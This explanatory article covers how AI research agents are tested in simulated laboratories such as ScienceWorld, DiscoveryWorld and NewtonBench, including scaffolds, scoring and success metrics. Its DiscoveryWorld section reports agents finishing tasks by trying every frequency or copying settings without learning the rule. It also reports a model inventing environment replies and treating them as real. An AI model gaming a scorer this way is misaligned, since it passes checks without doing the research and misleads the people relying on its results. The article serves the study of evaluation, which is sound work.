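# Testing AI scientists in simulated laboratories: what the results show about research ability

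## What is a simulated research environment, and why test AI in one?

A simulated research environment is a computer program that replaces a physical laboratory in a test of an AI system. The AI system requests an experiment, such as heating a sample to 80 degrees, and the program returns a result. After a series of experiments, the AI system states what it has found. The people who built the program already know the right answer, so they can mark the conclusion. *ChemWorld* (2026), which describes a programmable chemistry environment, lists five recent environments that all run as cycles of hypothesis, experiment, observation and inference. They are meant to measure whether an AI system can carry out research, rather than whether it knows what past research found.

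The systems under test are agents, which are language models that run in a loop. The model takes an action through a tool, reads the result, and picks its next action. The software around the model is the scaffold. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), the scaffold formats the prompts, passes the model's requests to the right tool, adds each observation to the conversation history, and repeats until a stopping condition is met.

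A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, and a small change in the scaffold can change the score a great deal. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on *TALES*, their suite of text games for testing agents, which they have kept updating. They ran the model with and without a tool that submits one command at a time. Without the tool, the model often kept writing after its first command, invented the game's replies, and treated them as real. This happened in 478 of the 1,100 responses they audited. The average score on matched games was 5.3% without the tool and 38.9% with it.

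### One cycle of research

Experimental research starts with a question and a hypothesis, then moves through experiment, observation and revision of the hypothesis to a conclusion. A task from *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) shows how this work is divided among the agent, the environment and the scorer. ScienceWorld is a text-based simulated world with ten connected places, such as a kitchen and a workshop, where agents perform experiments from the elementary-school curriculum. The task, one of 30, is to find out whether a substance conducts electricity. In the harder version, the substance has an invented name, such as "unknown substance B", so the agent cannot get the answer from reading.

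The environment gives the agent the task of testing whether the substance conducts electricity, then putting it in the blue box if it does or the green box if it does not. The agent may start with a guess as its hypothesis. To test it, the agent fetches the substance, walks to the workshop, and connects a battery, wires, the substance and a light bulb, attaching one terminal with each command. The environment checks whether the circuit is complete and everything in it conducts. When the agent examines the bulb, the environment returns a line of text describing it as on or off.

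Revision is the interesting step. A dark bulb has at least two explanations, an insulating substance or a badly wired circuit. To tell them apart, the agent can replace the substance with a metal fork and check the bulb again, though the task text doesn't suggest this. The agent then gives its conclusion by moving the substance to a box.

The scorer is a separate program that tracks the state of the simulated world. It awards partial credit for milestones and raises the total to 1.0 when the substance is in the right box. It does not check the agent's reasoning, so an agent that skips the circuit can still pick the right box by luck. *DiscoveryWorld* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024), a harder environment from some of the same researchers, added separate marks for the procedure and the explanation.

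The hidden truth in this task is whether substance B conducts. A hidden truth is the rule, cause or finding that the builders know and the agent must discover. The environment has to contain the hidden truth so that its readings agree with it, but must reveal it only through experiments. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026), a benchmark that draws on the records of real laboratories, gives the agent only the notebooks and data that the laboratory had at some cutoff point. The environment and the scorer also get what the laboratory found afterwards.

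Most environments also set an experimental budget, a limit on the experiments, samples or days that an agent may use. Without one, an agent could try everything instead of choosing which experiments to run. Wang and colleagues stopped each attempt at 100 actions. Wan and Zhu count their budgets in units such as laboratory days, and for most tasks allow one to three times what an expert's approach would use. An agent can therefore test a few plausible hypotheses but not all of them.

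### Why simulate?

The usual reason for testing AI in simulation is cost. Jansen and colleagues call real-world experiments "often prohibitively expensive or infeasible" for developing and evaluating agents. The cost is clearest when a study needs many runs. Ríos-García and colleagues base their findings on more than 25,000 agent runs, which would have taken nearly three years of round-the-clock work if each had needed just one hour at a laboratory bench.

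Simulated experiments also take less time. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that runs every protocol an agent proposes in a software copy of an automated laboratory before any robot moves. The copy skips through incubations and other waiting periods and uses no reagents, so the agent can correct a protocol many times before the first physical attempt.

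The safety of a simulation is a more mixed benefit. An agent in ScienceWorld can boil a substance over a campfire without burning itself, so Wang and colleagues warn against treating its actions as a demonstration of safe procedure. Since an environment without hazards doesn't test caution, a high score in it is not evidence that an agent is cautious.

Laboratory experiments are hard to repeat exactly because reagents vary from batch to batch and samples get used up. In DiscoveryWorld, a random seed number determines each version of a task. Researchers can use the same seed to give two agents exactly the same world, or change it to give one agent the same kind of problem with different data and a different solution.

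The main advantage of a simulated environment for measurement is probably that the correct answer is known. In real research nobody knows the answer in advance, and a confident wrong conclusion can look just like a right one until somebody repeats the work. Psychologists faced this problem with human subjects well before anyone tested language models.

### Earlier discovery machines and human subjects

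The idea of a machine that does science is about as old as artificial intelligence. Ríos-García and colleagues trace it to DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Carl Djerassi developed in 1965. DENDRAL inferred a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the fragments the molecule breaks into. It generated candidate structures, compared each with the spectrum and eliminated those that did not fit, and people could inspect every step. The robot scientist Adam, which dates from 2004 and worked in genetics, handled more of the research process. Jansen and colleagues count it among the early systems that generated hypotheses, designed experiments and carried them out with robots. They also note that such systems are expensive and limited to one kind of task.

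The simulated laboratory has a different origin, in cognitive psychology. In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning*, Klahr and Dunbar (1988) taught people to use an electronic device and then asked them to discover how an unfamiliar function worked. Klahr (1994), in *Children, Adults, and Machines as Discovery Systems*, recounts that the device was a programmable toy tank called BigTrak, and that later studies used a computer version with the same functions. Subjects wrote short programs that included the mystery key, "RPT", and watched what the tank did. Nobody told them whether they were right, and they had to decide for themselves when to stop.

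Nearly all the adults, who were university students, found the rule, while nearly all the children, aged 8 to 11, did not. Most of the children who failed were sure they had succeeded. The two groups hardly differed in time spent, hypotheses proposed or experiments run. An observer could not have told the successes from the failures by these measures or by the subjects' confidence, only by checking their answers against the known rule.

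A follow-up study always gave subjects a wrong suggestion about the key. When the true rule was implausible, 56% of adults found it, but only 13% of children did. Prior beliefs can thus hinder discovery, and simulated tasks can measure by how much. *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment* (Dunbar, 1989) brought the method closer to real science by having subjects run simulated experiments to find out how genes are controlled.

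Klahr describes discovery as searching through possible hypotheses, searching through possible experiments, and weighing the evidence that connects the two. He complained that the discovery programs of his day mostly left out the practical side of getting data and assumed that the data already existed. Environments for AI agents at least require the agent to choose experiments. But like the psychologists' tasks, they are quicker and easier than real science. Schunn and Klahr (2000) observed that people spent no more than about 30 minutes on the BigTrak problem, while scientists work on their problems for years and succeed much less often.

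### Exam knowledge and practical ability

By 2022, language models could answer more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions on school science exams. Wang and colleagues built ScienceWorld to test whether those answers reflected knowledge that a model could use. *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports that models with an "A" on the exam failed more than 90% of ScienceWorld, although both covered the same material.

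In the original ScienceWorld tests, two agents started from an 11-billion-parameter model trained on science questions, and each then learned from more than 200,000 examples of expert actions in the environment. Both averaged 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best agent had only 1.5 million parameters and learned by trial and error in the environment, and it averaged 0.17. These averages include partial credit, so "failed more than 90%" means that the two larger agents earned about 8% of the available points, not that they failed more than 90% of the tasks.

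The failures also had little to do with science. The agents got lost between rooms and could not reliably put a liquid in a container. On one task, finding any non-living thing and placing it in a box, choosing randomly among valid actions scored 0.63, better than every trained agent. Wang and colleagues included pairs of tasks, one with a familiar substance and one with an unknown substance, to separate looking up an answer from finding it by experiment. No difference appeared between the two, because the agents rarely got far enough for their knowledge to help. The 2022 result is therefore good evidence that exam success did not bring practical competence, but weak evidence about experimental reasoning.

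Scores have since risen close to the maximum. In early 2025 the best models in TALES, which includes the 30 ScienceWorld tasks, scored in the low 80s out of 100, and Ai2 was still quoting that figure in April 2026. The current TALES results are higher, at 96.3 for Claude Opus 4.7, 95.2 for GPT-5.4 and 95.0 for Claude Opus 5. These models had 100 actions per attempt and a prompt of a few lines with no hints about the environment. The exam-trained agents of 2022 had practised on ScienceWorld tasks and the simulator had helped them pick valid commands, so the improvement is larger than the difference in scores.

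Some of the rise may come from memory, since ScienceWorld and its model solutions have been public for years, although the many randomised versions of each task limit how much memory can help. A more basic limitation is that the tasks ask an agent to repeat textbook findings, which Jansen and colleagues point out requires neither new ideas nor systematic search. A score of 96 shows that an agent can carry out a known kind of experiment from start to finish. Harder environments are needed to test whether it can find something out without being told what kind of experiment to run.

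### Where the readings come from

Environments differ most in where their readings come from. Wan and Zhu arrange these sources as a ladder, with the real laboratory at the top. For example, suppose a laboratory has measured a reaction's yield at 60 and 80 degrees, and an agent requests the yield at 70.

Fixed data is at the bottom of the ladder. The agent receives a file with the two measurements and can only analyse them. The numbers are real and the test is cheap to run, but the agent never chooses an experiment, so the test covers only half of Klahr's double search.

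A rule-based simulator uses an equation its builders wrote to compute the yield at 70 degrees, 71.3 degrees or any other condition the rules cover. The builders know the underlying truth exactly, and they can invent a world that appears in no model's training data. But that world contains only what they put into it. Circuits in ScienceWorld have no electrical resistance, so its agents never encounter a poor conductor. Similarly, a simulated lab has contaminated flasks or drifting instruments only if someone programmed them.

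A replay returns measurements from a past experiment, including the real instrument's noise and quirks. The agent can only get results for conditions that were tested, so if the experiment was run at 60 and 80 degrees, it can't get a reading at 70. The list of available conditions may also give the agent a hint, since it shows which ones human researchers thought were worth testing. If the measurements are public, they may also have been in the model's training data.

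A twin is an environment fitted to one laboratory's data. If the laboratory recorded results at 60 and 80 degrees, the twin returns those values and calculates an estimate for 70. This restores much of the agent's freedom to choose conditions near the recorded ones. But some readings now come from a model, which somebody has to build and check for each laboratory. At 300 degrees the record may offer no basis for an estimate, and the twin must then report that it has none instead of returning a number.

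In a live laboratory, the agent can run the reaction at 70 degrees and get a real result, as it can for any experiment the equipment can perform. But live experiments involve the costs, delays and hazards that a simulation avoids. The agent's conclusions also usually can't be checked against a known answer, unless somebody has already solved the problem.

The ladder ranks environments by how close they are to reality, not by how useful they are. A replay ranks above a simulator, but a simulator gives an agent more freedom to design experiments, so it can be better for testing whether agents choose good ones.

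### Counting successes over several attempts

An agent's results vary from run to run, so a single attempt at a task is poor evidence. Researchers repeat the task and report either pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because a company needs an agent that handles the same request properly every time.

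If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) is $1-(1-p)^k$, and the chance that all k attempts succeed (pass^k) is $p^k$. With a success rate of 50% and five attempts, pass@k is $1-0.5^5$, or about 97%, and pass^k is $0.5^5$, or about 3%, so the same agent can look nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on which metric its developers report.

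In practice p is unknown, so researchers estimate pass^k and pass@k from n runs with c successes. The estimate of pass^k is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes. The estimate of pass@k is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With six successes in ten runs and k = 2, the estimates are 33% for pass^2 and 87% for pass@2.

An average over many tasks can mislead here because each task has its own success rate, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. If an agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50%, the same as in the coin-flip example, but its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 50%. Small samples can also mislead. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a run of failures does not prove a true success rate of zero, even though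 the usual formula then gives an error of zero. An agent that solves a task 45% of the time will fail five times in a row about once in twenty.

For research, the choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether anyone can recognise a success. A programmer with good automatic tests can generate five solutions and keep the one that works, so pass@5 is useful. A scientist who receives five different explanations of the same data has no such test, or the research would be unnecessary, so the stricter measure, pass^k, is often more relevant. Ríos-García and colleagues found that pass^k fell below 0.05 within four to six attempts in two of their simulated domains, working out a molecule's structure from spectra and identifying the ions in a solution. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

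## How does a complete virtual laboratory test work?

Researchers at Ai2, Microsoft Research and the University of Arizona released DiscoveryWorld in 2024. It has all the parts of a virtual laboratory test: a world to explore, instruments, a limit on actions, a hidden truth, an automatic scorer, and results from human scientists for comparison. The agent plays a scientist in a colony on Planet X. It receives an assignment, such as finding out why some colonists fall ill after eating local food, but no guidance on how to do it.

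### The world and its instruments

The world is a grid of 32 by 32 tiles. A tile can hold objects, and objects can hold other objects, so a jar can stand on a table and contain a sample. At each step, the agent receives text that describes its surroundings, normally everything within three tiles, and lists what it is carrying and which directions it can move in. Researchers can add a picture of a wider area. The agent then picks one action.

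Jansen and colleagues defined 14 actions, most of them everyday ones such as moving, taking an object, opening a door, reading a document or talking to a colonist. An agent takes nearly all its measurements with one general action, using one object on another. For example, "use spectrometer on soil" returns a spectrum, and the same command with a thermometer returns a temperature. This works for almost any pairing because every object consists of materials with measurable properties, including density, acidity and radiation level. An agent can therefore collect many readings that are irrelevant to its problem.

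Language models in 2024 were bad at navigating, so agents also get two "handicap" actions. One teleports the agent to a named place, such as the science lab. The other puts it beside any object it has already seen.

### Eight themes and 120 tasks

The tasks come in eight themes, each with an easy, a normal and a challenge version.

| Theme | What the agent must find out | What makes the challenge version harder than the normal one |
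|---|---|---|
| Proteomics | Which animal species came from elsewhere, judging by its unusual protein levels | Three proteins to compare instead of two |
| Chemistry | Which mixture of chemicals removes rust | Four chemicals instead of three |
| Archaeology | Which unknown artefact is the oldest | The agent must work out which of four radioisotopes tracks age, instead of reading the age off an instrument |
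| Reactor Lab | How a crystal's resonance frequency depends on one of its properties | A quadratic relationship instead of a linear one |
| Plant Nutrients | Which soil nutrients a seed needs | A logical combination of nutrients instead of one nutrient at one level |
| Space Sick | Why colonists fall ill | The agent must find a new way to detect the cause |
| Rocket Science | The properties of the planet that determine a rocket's orbit | Propellant to choose and measure as well |
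| Translation | What the words of an unknown language mean | Longer sentences, with a quantity and a colour |

The easy versions simplify the problem and often confine it to a single small room. In easy Chemistry, for example, one of the four chemicals removes the rust by itself, so the agent doesn't need to mix anything.

The themes call for different kinds of search. In Chemistry, the rust on a test object gets lighter as the mixture approaches the right proportions, so an agent can improve its mixture step by step without any theory of rust. Plant Nutrients starts with a field of 12 seeds, some of which have sprouted, and the agent has to infer a rule from which ones sprouted and which didn't.

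The test has 24 kinds of task, covering eight themes at three difficulty levels. Each kind has five versions, generated from different random seeds, for a total of 120 tasks. In Proteomics, for example, a new seed changes which animal is the outlier and where the animals start. The simulator could generate many more versions, but Jansen and colleagues stopped at five because of the cost. They allowed agents 100 steps on easy tasks and 1,000 on the others, and estimated that one pass through all 120 tasks would cost about $3,400 to $8,400, depending on the agent.

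### A worked example: tuning a reactor

In the normal version of Reactor Lab, the agent has four "quantum crystals". Each belongs in its own reactor slot, which the agent must tune to the crystal's resonance frequency. The agent knows two of the frequencies and has to work out the other two. The science lab next door has instruments that measure five properties: density, temperature, radioactivity, size and spectrum. Only one of these determines the frequency. With seed 1, the hidden rule is that the frequency equals 96 times the density reading plus 102.

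Suppose the two known crystals have density readings of 5.0 and 8.0 and frequencies of 582 and 870 hertz (these readings are invented, but they follow the rule). The agent can fit a straight line:

$$\text{slope}=\frac{870-582}{8.0-5.0}=96,\qquad \text{intercept}=582-96\times 5.0=102$$

If an unknown crystal has a density reading of 6.5, its frequency should be 96 × 6.5 + 102 = 726 hertz.

A straight line passes through any two points, so two known crystals aren't enough to show which rule is right. If the same two crystals have temperatures of 20 and 26 degrees, the rule "48 times the temperature minus 378" also fits their frequencies exactly. For an unknown crystal at 21 degrees, it predicts 630 hertz instead of 726. The agent has to treat each rule as a hypothesis, try its prediction on a reactor and see whether the reactor starts. The challenge version has the same problem, since it supplies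 three known crystals and a quadratic rule has three coefficients.

The agent also has to be precise. A reactor starts only if its setting is within 2 hertz of the right value, according to *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study of an agent that tests its own beliefs. If the predicted setting changes by 96 hertz per unit of density, rounding a density reading from 6.53 to 6.5 shifts the prediction by almost 3 hertz, and the reactor stays off.

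### Three scores for one attempt

DiscoveryWorld reports three separate scores. The completion score is 1 if the agent finished the assignment and 0 if it did not. The procedure score counts the useful steps the agent took. The knowledge score depends on whether the agent stated the discovery.

The table below lists the items on the Reactor Lab scorecard and the points two imaginary agents would earn. One agent never measures anything and tries every frequency until the reactors start. The other measures every crystal with every instrument, starts the two reactors it already has frequencies for, and then gives up.

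| Scorecard item | Maximum | Tries every frequency | Measures, then gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion: task finished | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Procedure: crystals picked up | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Procedure: instruments used | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Procedure: crystals examined with the critical instrument | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Procedure: unknown reactors' frequencies changed | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Procedure: unknown reactors' frequencies correct | 2 | 2 | 0 |
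| Procedure: reactors started | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Knowledge: states that frequency depends on density | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge: states the rule, 96 × density + 102 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can finish the task without discovering anything by trying every frequency. If the frequencies lie somewhere between 500 and 900 hertz, about 80 settings spaced 5 hertz apart will cover the range. Two reactors then need at most 160 trials, which fit within 1,000 steps if each trial takes two or three. Jansen and colleagues saw some of their human players resort to trying every frequency when they got stuck.

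The agent that gives up scores higher for procedure than the other agent, 15 points to 12, so a procedure score alone is weak evidence of discovery. Wang and colleagues ran three existing agents on the normal Reactor Lab with GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. The agents scored between 70% and 74% for procedure and zero for both completion and knowledge.

An agent can also complete Plant Nutrients tasks without the relevant knowledge. In the same tests, one agent completed 9 of 12 challenge tasks with a knowledge score of zero, probably because an agent can copy the soil settings of a spot where a seed has already sprouted without learning which nutrients mattered.

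To score knowledge, DiscoveryWorld sends everything the agent wrote down to GPT-4o with one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether the text "clearly" states that frequency depends on density. GPT-4o can make grading mistakes. An agent that worked out the rule but never wrote it down gets no credit for it, so a low knowledge score can reflect poor note-taking rather than poor understanding.

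### Trouble with doors or trouble with discovery?

An agent that fails Reactor Lab may be unable to find the rule, or it may be unable to find the science lab. Jansen and colleagues wrote ten unit tests to separate these problems. Each one tests an everyday skill and needs no discovery:

- holding a conversation with a colonist
- measuring an item and putting it in the container for that range of values
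- placing an object in a container
- giving an object to someone
- reading the colony's message feed
- searching a house and its surroundings for a flag
- getting through a maze of doors
- using keys to open doors
- finding a particular room
- delivering a warning to people who keep moving

The clearest results came from the Hypothesizer, an agent that keeps written notes of its hypotheses and measurements. Using GPT-4o, it could handle objects and instruments, and it passed all five runs of each of six tests, including the one on measuring. But it had trouble finding its way around. It failed every run of both door tests, and passed only one run in five when it had to find a room or catch up with moving people.

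The agent's notes from a successful Proteomics task show the same weakness. The agent walked up to what it thought was a pink animal, used the protein meter and found that it was measuring grass. It later tried the meter on a plant. Once it had readings for all five species, the answer was easy to see, because four had protein A levels between 0.73 and 0.87 and the fifth, the "vortisquid", had 0.38.

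The unit tests are most useful for interpreting failures in Reactor Lab, where the Hypothesizer completed none of its 15 tasks with GPT-4o. Navigation is an unlikely explanation because the agent can teleport between rooms, and it has already shown that it can use instruments. But the unit tests don't completely rule out mistakes in handling equipment, because they test one skill at a time and last at most 100 steps, while a full task can need hundreds of steps in a row. An agent with a 1% chance of making a fatal error at each step would get through 100 steps only 37% of the time.

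### How well do human scientists do?

Jansen and colleagues recruited 11 scientists through the freelancing platform Upwork. All had a master's degree or doctorate in a natural science and some experience with two-dimensional games. They had to complete a tutorial first, and then had up to an hour for each task. They played only the normal and challenge versions, because an easy version could have revealed the answer to a harder one, and they all played seed 0. Between 9 and 11 people attempted each task.

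On average, the human participants completed 66% of the tasks and scored 55% for knowledge. Their average completion rate was 76% on normal tasks and 56% on challenge tasks. Everyone who tried the challenge versions of Proteomics and Translation completed them. Only one of nine people completed the challenge version of Space Sick, and the same was true of Rocket Science.

These results are a useful reference point, but the scientists and agents worked under different conditions. The scientists could use spreadsheets, while none of the agents' 14 actions runs a calculation. Agents could teleport, but people spent an average of 628 of their 717 steps walking. People also carried knowledge from one task to the next, whereas the agents started each task afresh. A person gave the scientists' notes full, half or no credit, while GPT-4o assessed the agents' knowledge by answering the scorecard questions.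 The gap in completion is therefore easier to interpret than the gap in knowledge.

### The agents of 2024

The original agent results are now out of date because they all used GPT-4o. Jansen and colleagues tested three scaffolds. ReAct, a widely used design, has the model write a short thought before each action. Plan-and-Execute has it write one step of a plan, carry it out and then write the next. The Hypothesizer adds the notes described above.

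| | Easy | Normal | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct: completion | 38% | 18% | 18% |
| ReAct: knowledge | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Plan-and-Execute: completion | 18% | 18% | 15% |
| Plan-and-Execute: knowledge | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| Hypothesizer: completion | 28% | 23% | 8% |
| Hypothesizer: knowledge | 34% | 19% | 8% |

Each figure is based on 40 runs, so 18% means seven successes. That is too few runs to rank the three agents with confidence, but the gap between their scores and the scientists' 76% and 56% is too large to be chance.

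Part of that gap comes from the scaffolds. The ReAct agent's prompt held only about its last 40 steps. Measuring four crystals with five instruments takes 20 steps, not counting walking, so the agent could easily lose its early readings before it had the later ones. But lost readings can't be the whole explanation, because the Hypothesizer kept its measurements in its notes and still completed no Reactor Lab task. On easy Reactor Lab tasks, ReAct scored 40% for knowledge but completed none of them, so it sometimes stated the relationship and then failed to use it.

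### What have newer agents achieved?

Two studies from October 2026 ran newer models on parts of DiscoveryWorld. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on Reactor Lab and Plant Nutrients, with 12 new versions of each task at each level and a limit of 320 actions. The table compares their results with those of the scientists and GPT-4o. Each cell lists completion first, then knowledge.

| | Scientists | GPT-4o, ReAct | GPT-5.4, ReAct | GPT-5.4, Hypothesizer | GPT-5.4, EvoBelief |
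|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Lab, normal | 60%, 36% | 0%, 20% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 83%, 79% |
| Reactor Lab, challenge | 33%, 25% | 0%, 20% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 58%, 63% |
| Plant Nutrients, normal | 100%, 64% | 60%, 0% | 42%, 17% | 50%, 0% | 75%, 75% |
| Plant Nutrients, challenge | 70%, 32% | 40%, 0% | 50%, 0% | 75%, 0% | 83%, 33% |

Replacing the model without changing the scaffold helped less than one might expect. ReAct still completed no Reactor Lab tasks, and it did about as well on Plant Nutrients as it had in 2024. The Hypothesizer did much better on Plant Nutrients, where it had completed nothing with GPT-4o, but its knowledge score stayed at zero. The newer runs were allowed only about a third as many actions as the original ones, so they may understate how much the models have improved.

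The large gains came with EvoBelief, a scaffold that treats every belief about the environment as a hypothesis to test. In Reactor Lab, it collects measurements, fits several rival rules and uses each one to predict the frequency of a crystal not used in the fitting. It records each prediction before testing it. The two known crystals make this test necessary. EvoBelief then uses a rule that passes to set the target reactor. Across 24 tasks, it rejected 296 rival rules and accepted 18, of which 17 started the reactor.

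EvoBelief had higher completion rates in Reactor Lab than the scientists, but GPT-5.4 did not do all of the work. Ordinary code, which Wang and colleagues had written in advance, fitted the rules and turned the tests into sequences of actions. The result shows that a 2026 model can solve these tasks when good experimental method is already built into the program around it. It is much weaker evidence that the model would come up with that method on its own.

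The second study, *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), covered all eight themes, but only at the easy level. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a ReAct agent completed 7 of 16 tasks (44%), close to the 38% of 2024. A scaffold, which had revised itself after practice runs, completed 15. During practice it guessed at hidden rules, tested the guesses in fresh copies of the environment and kept those that the tests supported.

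The practice runs used the same eight themes with different seeds, so the agent had met each kind of problem before the test. Jansen and colleagues recommended this arrangement for agents that need training, but their own agents had no practice, so the 94% is not comparable with their 38%. Two other methods of revising the scaffold reached 75% and 88%, which suggests that much of the gain came from practice itself. Gains from practice don't always extend to new seeds. In RSI-Bench's *Improve a Scientific Discovery Agent*, a small online test with an unnamed model, one revised scaffold completed every Chemistry task on the seeds it had practised with but none on new ones.

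Neither October study used the strongest models of late 2026 or ran all 120 tasks, so neither directly updates the 2024 averages.

### Checking Ai2's account

In April 2026, before these studies appeared, Ai2 published an article describing DiscoveryWorld as a test that scientists pass and agents mostly fail. Ai2 wrote that "practicing human scientists find all of the discoveries". For each of the 16 tasks the scientists attempted, at least one of them completed it, so the claim is true of the group but misleading about individuals. A typical participant failed about a third of the tasks, and the average knowledge score in the challenge version of Archaeology was 9%. Elsewhere in the article, Ai2 gives a more representative figure of about 70%, close to the measured 66%.

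Ai2 also writes that "recent leading agents" fail about 80% of the normal and challenge tasks. It names no models, but the implied success rate of about 20% is very close to the 18% that ReAct with GPT-4o achieved at both levels. The article quotes Peter Jansen, who led the work on DiscoveryWorld, as saying that the best systems "a year ago" could not solve most of the easy problems, which matches the 38% from 2024. The 20% figure is therefore probably a two-year-old result, not a measurement of the agents available in April 2026. Jansen doubted that newer systems were much better. The October results support him for plain ReAct agents in Reactor Lab but count against him for agents with specialised scaffolds.

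The article and the original paper also differ in emphasis on what an agent may already know. Ai2 says the fictional settings stop agents from relying on prior knowledge. Jansen and colleagues say they made the tasks "realistic (but simplified)" so that agents could apply what they know. The two descriptions are partly compatible, and their NeurIPS abstract also calls the setting fictional. No textbook contains the number 96 or the nutrient needs of plants on Planet X, so an agent can't recall those answers.

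But prior knowledge helps agents a great deal in reaching them. In Archaeology, the agent has to know that stone tools are older than bronze ones and that radioisotopes decay over time. In Rocket Science, it can measure the planet's radius by the method Eratosthenes used for the Earth. Agents that know more science have an advantage in DiscoveryWorld, as they would in a real laboratory, so a higher score may reflect better knowledge as well as better experiments.

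## Can agents find laws that they cannot have memorised?

In DiscoveryWorld, an agent can't recall the rule for the reactor's crystals, because Jansen and colleagues made it up. But when the task is to find a real law, such as how a pendulum's period depends on its length, an agent can give the right formula without running any experiments, because the formula is in physics textbooks. A correct answer is then no evidence that the agent can do research.

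*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do from memory alone. The researchers described the experiments behind 20 classic laws, such as Ohm's law and Boyle's law, to nine language models and asked for a formula without showing them any data. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, submitted a formula that correctly predicted hidden test results in 57% of its attempts. When the researchers altered the laws behind the same experiments, none of its attempts succeeded.

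### Four ways to rule out recall

The mildest way to guard against memorisation is to keep a law's formula and change its constants. An agent that remembers the formula then has only a number or two left to fit. Altering the formula itself removes more of this advantage. In one SciGame task, for example, the electric force between two charges is inversely proportional to the distance, rather than to its square as in the real law.

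With both remedies, the agent still knows which quantities matter. Builders can go further and invent unfamiliar physics, with forces that reverse over time or particles that the agent can't see. They can also keep a real equation but hide the names of its variables. An agent that sees x₁ and x₂ instead of a mass and a distance has much less to remind it of a known law.

### What the agent knows at the start

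*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters known laws in 12 areas of physics, including gravitation and radioactive decay, to make 324 tasks. In a simple gravitation task, the agent picks two masses and a distance, and the simulator returns the force. In harder tasks the altered law is one part of a larger system, so the readings reflect it only indirectly. As *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, the agent already knows the relevant variables in every task and has to find the formula that connects them.

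In 2025, GPT-5 found a formula of the right form in 73% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 65%. On the hardest combination of formula and system, they scored 30% and 14%. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has since tested three newer models, none of them among the strongest of 2026. The best of the three, Muse-Glimmer-30B, scored 67% with a plain ReAct scaffold. With EpiCompass, a scaffold that keeps a tree of the agent's hypotheses and the evidence for and against each, it scored 72% overall but only 17% on the hardest tasks.

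Knowing the original law can still help an agent find an altered version. Average accuracy in the 2025 tests ranged from 54% for the speed of sound to 18% for the Bose–Einstein distribution, a formula from quantum physics that Zheng and colleagues describe as the most obscure of the 12 laws. Agents may have done best where they knew the original well and only had to find the change, but the obscure laws may also be more complicated.

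*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the physics benchmarks NewtonBench, PhysGym and Gravity-Bench-v1 give away much of the structure of their problems. PhysGym has 97 interactive problems and lets researchers vary how much background the agent receives, so they can measure how much its prior knowledge helps. But the agent still gets a list of the variables it can control. *Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a limited budget for observing simulated gravitational systems, some of which depart from real physics. Each system has only two bodies, so there is little doubt about what to measure.

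| Benchmark | What the agent knows at the start | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench | The relevant variables | An altered version of a known law |
| PhysGym | The variables it can control, plus as much background as the researchers choose | A formula that connects the variables |
| Gravity-Bench | That two bodies are moving under gravity | The physics of their motion, which may differ from real gravity |
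| DiscoverPhysics | The particles it can see and a warning that the laws may be unusual | The force law and anything hidden that affects the motion |

### Twenty-two invented worlds

In May 2026, Wiemann and colleagues released DiscoverPhysics, a set of 22 simulated worlds, each with its own physics. They published the details of 11 worlds and kept the other 11 private so that future models can't learn the answers in training.

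An agent has up to 16 rounds to work out the physics of one world. In a typical round, it places test particles, choosing their starting positions and velocities and when to measure them. In some worlds it also sets their charges or masses. The simulator returns the particles' positions and velocities at the chosen times, with a small random error added to the positions. The agent can also propose a law and have a tool fit the law's constants to the data so far. At the end, it submits a short explanation in words and a Python function that predicts how particles will move.

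The simulator calculates the force between each pair of particles from one general equation:

$$\vec{F}=f(d,\,s_i,\,c_i,\,s_j,\,c_j,\,t)\;\vec{u}$$

The left side is the force on particle i from particle j. On the right, f is the strength of the force, d is the distance between the particles, and $\vec{u}$ is the direction of the line between them. The strength can also depend on time t and on two charges that each particle carries. The source charge s determines how strongly a particle acts on others, and the response charge c determines how strongly it reacts to them.

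In ordinary gravity, an object's mass determines both how strongly it pulls on other objects and how strongly they pull on it. A simulated law can give these roles to separate properties, s and c, so that particle j exerts a force of strength $s_j c_i/d$ on particle i at distance d. Suppose that a particle with s = 6 and c = 0 sits 2 units away from a probe with s = 0 and c = 1. The probe feels a force of 6 × 1/2 = 3, while the other particle feels nothing. An agent can use such a probe to map a field without disturbing it.

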